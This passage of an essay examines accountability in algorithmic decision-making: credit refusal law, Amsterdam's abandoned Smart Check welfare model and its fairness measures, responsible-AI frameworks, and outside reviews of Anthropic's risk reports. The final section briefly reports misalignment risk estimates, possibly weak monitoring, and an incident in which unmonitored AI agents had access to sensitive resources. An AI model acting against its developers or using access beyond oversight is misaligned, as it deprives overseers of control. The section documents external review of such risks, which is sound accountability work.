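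The law entitles a rejected loan applicant to a review, but the reviewer does not have to approve the loan, and the law sets no standard for deciding whether the model treated her correctly. In the United States, she has no general right even to a review. A notice that lists "missed payments" tells her what to improve before she next applies, but it explains nothing more about this refusal.

Her most serious complaint would be that the model disadvantages her ethnic group, for example by relying on postcode. Under European anti-discrimination law, if she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none, or justify an apparently neutral rule that puts her group at a disadvantage. An explanation that mentions postcode could be one such fact. Refusal rates for each group would be stronger evidence, but the lender holds the applications and may never have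 calculated them.

A Finnish case shows that such a complaint can succeed. A credit company refused a man after scoring him on characteristics that included his sex, first language, age and place of residence. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The counterfactual was strong evidence because the model used protected attributes directly. If the model had used postcode instead, someone would also have had to show how postcode affected each group.

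An American applicant faces two further obstacles. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex, so many have to estimate which groups their applicants belong to before they can compare those groups. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also proposed to stop recognising claims under the Act that concern unequal effects without discriminatory intent. Under that proposal, she would need evidence that the lender had chosen postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, even if she could show that the postcode rule excluded far more people from her group than from others. A notice listing the principal reasons for her refusal would not provide that evidence.

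State law may offer another route. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at their colleges, and that some of its refusal notices had given inaccurate reasons. A refused applicant could not have learned of either problem from the notice alone. In this case and the Finnish one, a public official pursued the complaint against the lender.

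## Responsible AI in practice, and the criticism that it remains an aspiration

The law sets minimum duties, but an organisation can go further and design a system to have all four properties from the start. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city began work on it in 2019 and stopped in November 2023, after a trial on real applicants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published in MIT Technology Review, describes the project. The article came out of a joint investigation with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the city gave the reporters several versions of the model.

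### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for social assistance and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first step so that investigators would look into fewer people and find more real errors among them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. One city document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

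Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model. Like the lender's formula, it adds up a contribution from each input, but each contribution follows a curve instead of a fixed weight. The first €5,000 of an applicant's assets might add nothing to her score, and the next €5,000 might add a lot. The method can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Anyone who has the curves can see what each fact contributed. The model turns the total into a risk score, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the cut-off for investigation as 0.56.

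The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, whose labels were partly subjective, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices. The training data also differed from the population the model would be used on, because more than half of the people in the data counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

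The city then had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
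| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, among those who did nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate and other applicants on the remaining measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups.

A model could meet the city's definition and still be more likely to flag a blameless non-Dutch applicant than a blameless Dutch one. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had done nothing wrong. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants in each group, it would meet the definition. But a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 19% chance of being investigated and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 25% chance, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless.

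The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

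To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data were worth investigating, compared with 40 of 100 Western applicants. Counting each of those 60 as 0.83 of a person and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 makes both sets add up to 50. Reversing the weights does the same for the Western applicants. The model is then less likely to associate a non-Western background with mistakes. In tests, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and the city found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the correction did not cover.

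### Consultation and disclosure

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. The developers dropped age and several other inputs in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop altogether. It wrote that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everybody with an algorithm was disproportionate. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council also wanted more transparency and democratic control.

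The council could only advise, and the project went ahead. Elected city councillors also had little say, since they learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thought the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

When Lighthouse Reports asked the city for code and documents, the city supplied them at once, whereas other authorities had resisted similar requests for a year or more. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only the totals. They had to trust the city's figures, but they could check its claims about bias without seeing anyone's file.

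The city also listed Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, but the entry, *Researchworthiness*, was still out of date after a change in September 2025. It marks Smart Check as out of use, yet repeats the claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. It gives no results from the pilot, so readers would not learn from it why the city abandoned the system.

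### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

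Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, a fault the city could have fixed easily. A model trained on data in which most people are suspect will tend to give everyone a high score. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The model was interpretable and the reporters had a copy, but they could not say why it erred against different people in the pilot than in the tests. Its curves show how it calculates a score, but not how the new applicants differed from the old ones or whether the investigators judged both groups by the same standard.

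The city gives a more favourable account. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claims about performance and false positives contradict the journalists' findings, which used totals the city had calculated for them. Both accounts remain uncertain because the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

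"Inconclusive" may fairly describe the bias. Whether a gap of 22% could be due to chance depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would do so about 3% of the time.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended in early November 2023 that it end the project. He argued that Smart Check carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but he conceded that the city could not rule out discrimination. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible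 for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and councillors endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Failure of responsible AI, or accountability at work

De Zwart regards Smart Check as a failure of responsible AI itself. He told the reporters that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and had still pursued a fundamentally bad idea. Correcting for nationality could leave migrant women at a disadvantage, and correcting for that could do the same to migrant women in certain districts. He also doubts that a government can legitimately judge people by what others did in the past. If he is right, a better model would not have helped, and the tools distracted the city from asking whether it should build a model at all.

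Others can point out that the process worked as intended. The city decided in advance to test whether the model was unbiased and whether it was better than caseworkers. It measured both and dropped the model when it could not show that it had passed. Groot Wassink later told councillors he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that parties would rightly have criticised him. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, because an official who expected to answer to a forum changed his conduct before the forum had to act. Smart Check ended within months of its first live applications, whereas parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal waited years for anyone to intervene.

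The second reading is right about the pilot but too generous about what came before it. The people the model would score had objected 20 months earlier that the project was disproportionate and asked the city to stop, and no one with power over the project had to answer them. Explainability also did less than the city may have hoped. It helped outsiders examine the design, but people found every bias by counting the model's mistakes in each group, which they could have done with a black box.

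Stopping the model also returned the work to caseworkers, whose decisions had their own bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. In a draft letter to councillors, apparently from 2024, the city describes its existing safeguards: a second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the forms do not ask about religion or origin. None of these safeguards measures how often caseworkers wrongly flag people in each group. Complaints are unlikely to show this either, because an applicant who was needlessly investigated cannot tell whether others were investigated less often. According to the letter, the city received 301 complaints about staff's treatment of people in three years, and only four complaints since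 2020 mentioned discrimination.

### Frameworks, certificates and internal review

Unlike Amsterdam, most organisations do not invent their own process. In the United States, many start from the voluntary framework that NIST published in 2023, which divides the work into four functions. A lender would govern by deciding who is responsible for its model and who may withdraw it, and map by describing the model's purpose and the people it affects. It would measure by testing the model, for example by comparing how often it refuses good payers in each group, and manage by deciding which problems to fix first and monitoring the results. The framework ties the four properties together sensibly, because the measurements go to people who have the authority to act on them. But it sets no limit on how unequal the refusals may be, and nobody has to check that the lender has followed it.

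ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, audit itself, have its senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An independent body can certify the management system, but the certificate does not cover the model's decisions. A lender that wrongly refuses far more people in one group than in another could still hold a certificate if it had assessed the gap and recorded its reasons for accepting it.

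Internal review has a similar limit. Before the pilot, Amsterdam assessed Smart Check's effects on privacy and human rights, followed an audit framework, and trained staff not to trust the model too much. These reviews could cover the plan and the test data, but the project failed because of the model's performance on new applicants, which no document could have shown in advance. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. A review before launch is therefore worth much less if nobody repeats the measurements afterwards.

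Having a policy is also much easier than measuring what it achieves. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, notes that the responsible AI policies of Microsoft, Google and IBM all require explainability but provide no way to measure it in deployed systems. He proposes a score for the share of decisions that lack an adequate explanation. It combines how much of the output an explanation accounts for, how far SHAP and LIME agree, and how stable explanations are over time. He applied it to a fraud detector that processed 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy, and found that 23% of its decisions lacked an adequate explanation.

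The attempt mostly shows how hard the measurement is. SHAP and LIME can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is true. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Pathak writes that the share of unexplained decisions rose by 0.8 percentage points a week for a year, which would add about 42 points, yet it ended at 23%. He also describes the system as failing its audit, although 23% is within the 25% limit he set.

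*Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) gives a reason why explanation tools can spread without helping the public. It cites interviews with 12 practitioners on projects for social good in the Global South, many of whom said they used explanation methods mainly to help get papers published. When Jin and Hamarneh showed neurosurgeons highlighted brain scans, one replied that the colours "were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything." In both situations, an organisation could accurately report that it uses explainable AI.

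### Principles that are too vague to fail

Critics who call responsible AI an aspiration may be making any of several claims. The oldest is that its principles are too vague for anyone to break. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on words such as fairness hides deep disagreement about what they require. Luke Munn, in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), called the principles meaningless, isolated from the work of engineers, and toothless.

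Amsterdam's experience partly answers the criticism that responsible AI principles are vague. The principle of fairness could not have stopped Smart Check until the city turned it into a figure it could calculate, and the model then failed. Any organisation can do the same. However, the city chose its own figure from at least four candidates that gave different results, and a less honest organisation could calculate them all and publish whichever looked best. A vague principle can become testable only if someone commits to a definition before seeing the results.

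Mittelstadt's more original argument is a comparison with medicine, whose ethical principles are just as abstract. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them a legal duty of care. Their profession has spent a long time working out what its principles mean in particular cases, and it has methods for applying them and bodies that can take away a doctor's licence. AI developers mostly have none of this. They work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect, and an engineer who builds a discriminatory model does not lose the right to practise.

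The best reply is that medicine did not always have these institutions either. From 1932 to 1972, US government doctors observed Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment from them, although the Nuremberg Code had required voluntary consent to experiments since 1947. After the press exposed the study, Congress passed a law in 1974 that required review boards for federally funded research on people. The law also created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, whose three principles are no more precise than those in AI guidelines. The principles still affect research because review boards use them, and researchers need a board's approval to run an experiment.

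This history shows that abstract principles can eventually govern conduct. It also supports Mittelstadt's argument, since the Nuremberg Code did not help the men in Tuskegee until institutions with power adopted its ideas.

### Enforcement and commercial incentives

Munn is right that the principles themselves are toothless, since no one can sue a company for breaching the OECD's recommendation or NIST's framework. But principles can prepare the way for law, and some have. The 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group called for transparency and human oversight, and the AI Act makes both into duties for high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed those duties. Much of responsible AI is still voluntary for a lender that refuses someone a loan today, but that could change when the duties take effect.

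Enforcement might not be enough if companies shape the rules in their own interest. Jin and colleagues describe "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethics for branding, or offers to regulate itself so that governments will not. They think the underlying problem is unchecked power: the people who decide what to build and who evaluate it rarely represent the people it will affect. They add that people usually apply ethical techniques to repair a system they have already decided to build, and that these techniques seldom lead anyone to question that decision. Amsterdam fits this description until the pilot. The city had no product to sell, so commercial motives are not the only cause.

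Ethics washing is hard to prove because a sincere company and a cynical one can publish the same principles. A company's conduct when a principle costs it money is more informative. Incentives can favour responsible conduct, which may be why companies that sell to other businesses tend to do better in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Where customers do not ask for information, a company has a commercial reason to act responsibly only if it expects fines, lawsuits or bad publicity.

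### The lack of an agreed test

Even a company that wanted to meet the goal might not know when it had. Definitions of fairness conflict, researchers measure faithfulness in incompatible ways, and there is no agreement on how much of each property is enough or how to trade one against another. IJmker said the questions Smart Check raised are where politics and ethics come in, "and that's something you cannot put into a checkbox."

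The strongest reply to the critics is that responsible AI as a whole can never be declared complete, but it could work as a set of minimum standards for particular uses. Similarly, no single test establishes that a hospital is good, but inspectors can check its infection rates and close a ward that fails. An authority might require that a benefits model, tested on at least a few thousand live applications, wrongly flag no group more than 1.2 times as often as another. Somebody would have to defend the choice of 1.2, and a system that met the standard could still be unjust in other ways. But people could agree that a system had failed without agreeing on what a perfectly responsible one would look like.

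### Anthropic's promises and its outside reviewers

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are a harder test of responsible AI than a city government, because they face strong competition and few binding rules. Their most detailed promises are about catastrophic harm rather than the treatment of individual applicants, but they also depend on transparency and accountability.

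In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. Its main reason was that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also thought that some of the strongest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

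The first reason may be correct, since a pause by one company does not stop its competitors. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and people who relied on the original promise had no way of knowing that it would lapse if the others did not join in. The explanation is also close to an admission that the critics are right about incentives. If a company cannot keep an expensive promise unless its rivals must do the same, voluntary commitments will tend to fail when they become expensive.

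Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and includes unflattering material that a company interested only in its image would probably have left out. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed at the time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out further incidents, including one in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

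The company also assesses itself in the report against standards it set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to its policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold as knowledge improves, but when it can change the thresholds it must stay below, outsiders need someone independent to judge the changes.

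METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has taken on part of that role. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

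Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The review is still informative because it distinguishes the claim that the risk is low from the claim that Anthropic has shown it to be low, which a reader of the company's report might confuse.

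METR had much more access for two reviews it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could state that the redactions existed and describe some of them, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they cannot check the reasoning, so although the fuller access made METR's judgement better informed, the public has to take more of it on trust.

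Some of METR's criticism has had an effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. The relationship has most of the parts of accountability, because Anthropic provides an account and METR questions and judges it. However, the only consequences are publicity and whatever changes Anthropic agrees to make.

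In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR's published reviews are evidence against the idea that these ties make it uncritical, but they do not resolve the objection about its authority.

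Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and report incidents it might prefer to keep quiet. But a bank cannot send its supervisor away, and if the supervisor finds a serious fault, the regulator can order the bank to fix it, whereas Anthropic's evaluators, from METR, would have to persuade the company to act.
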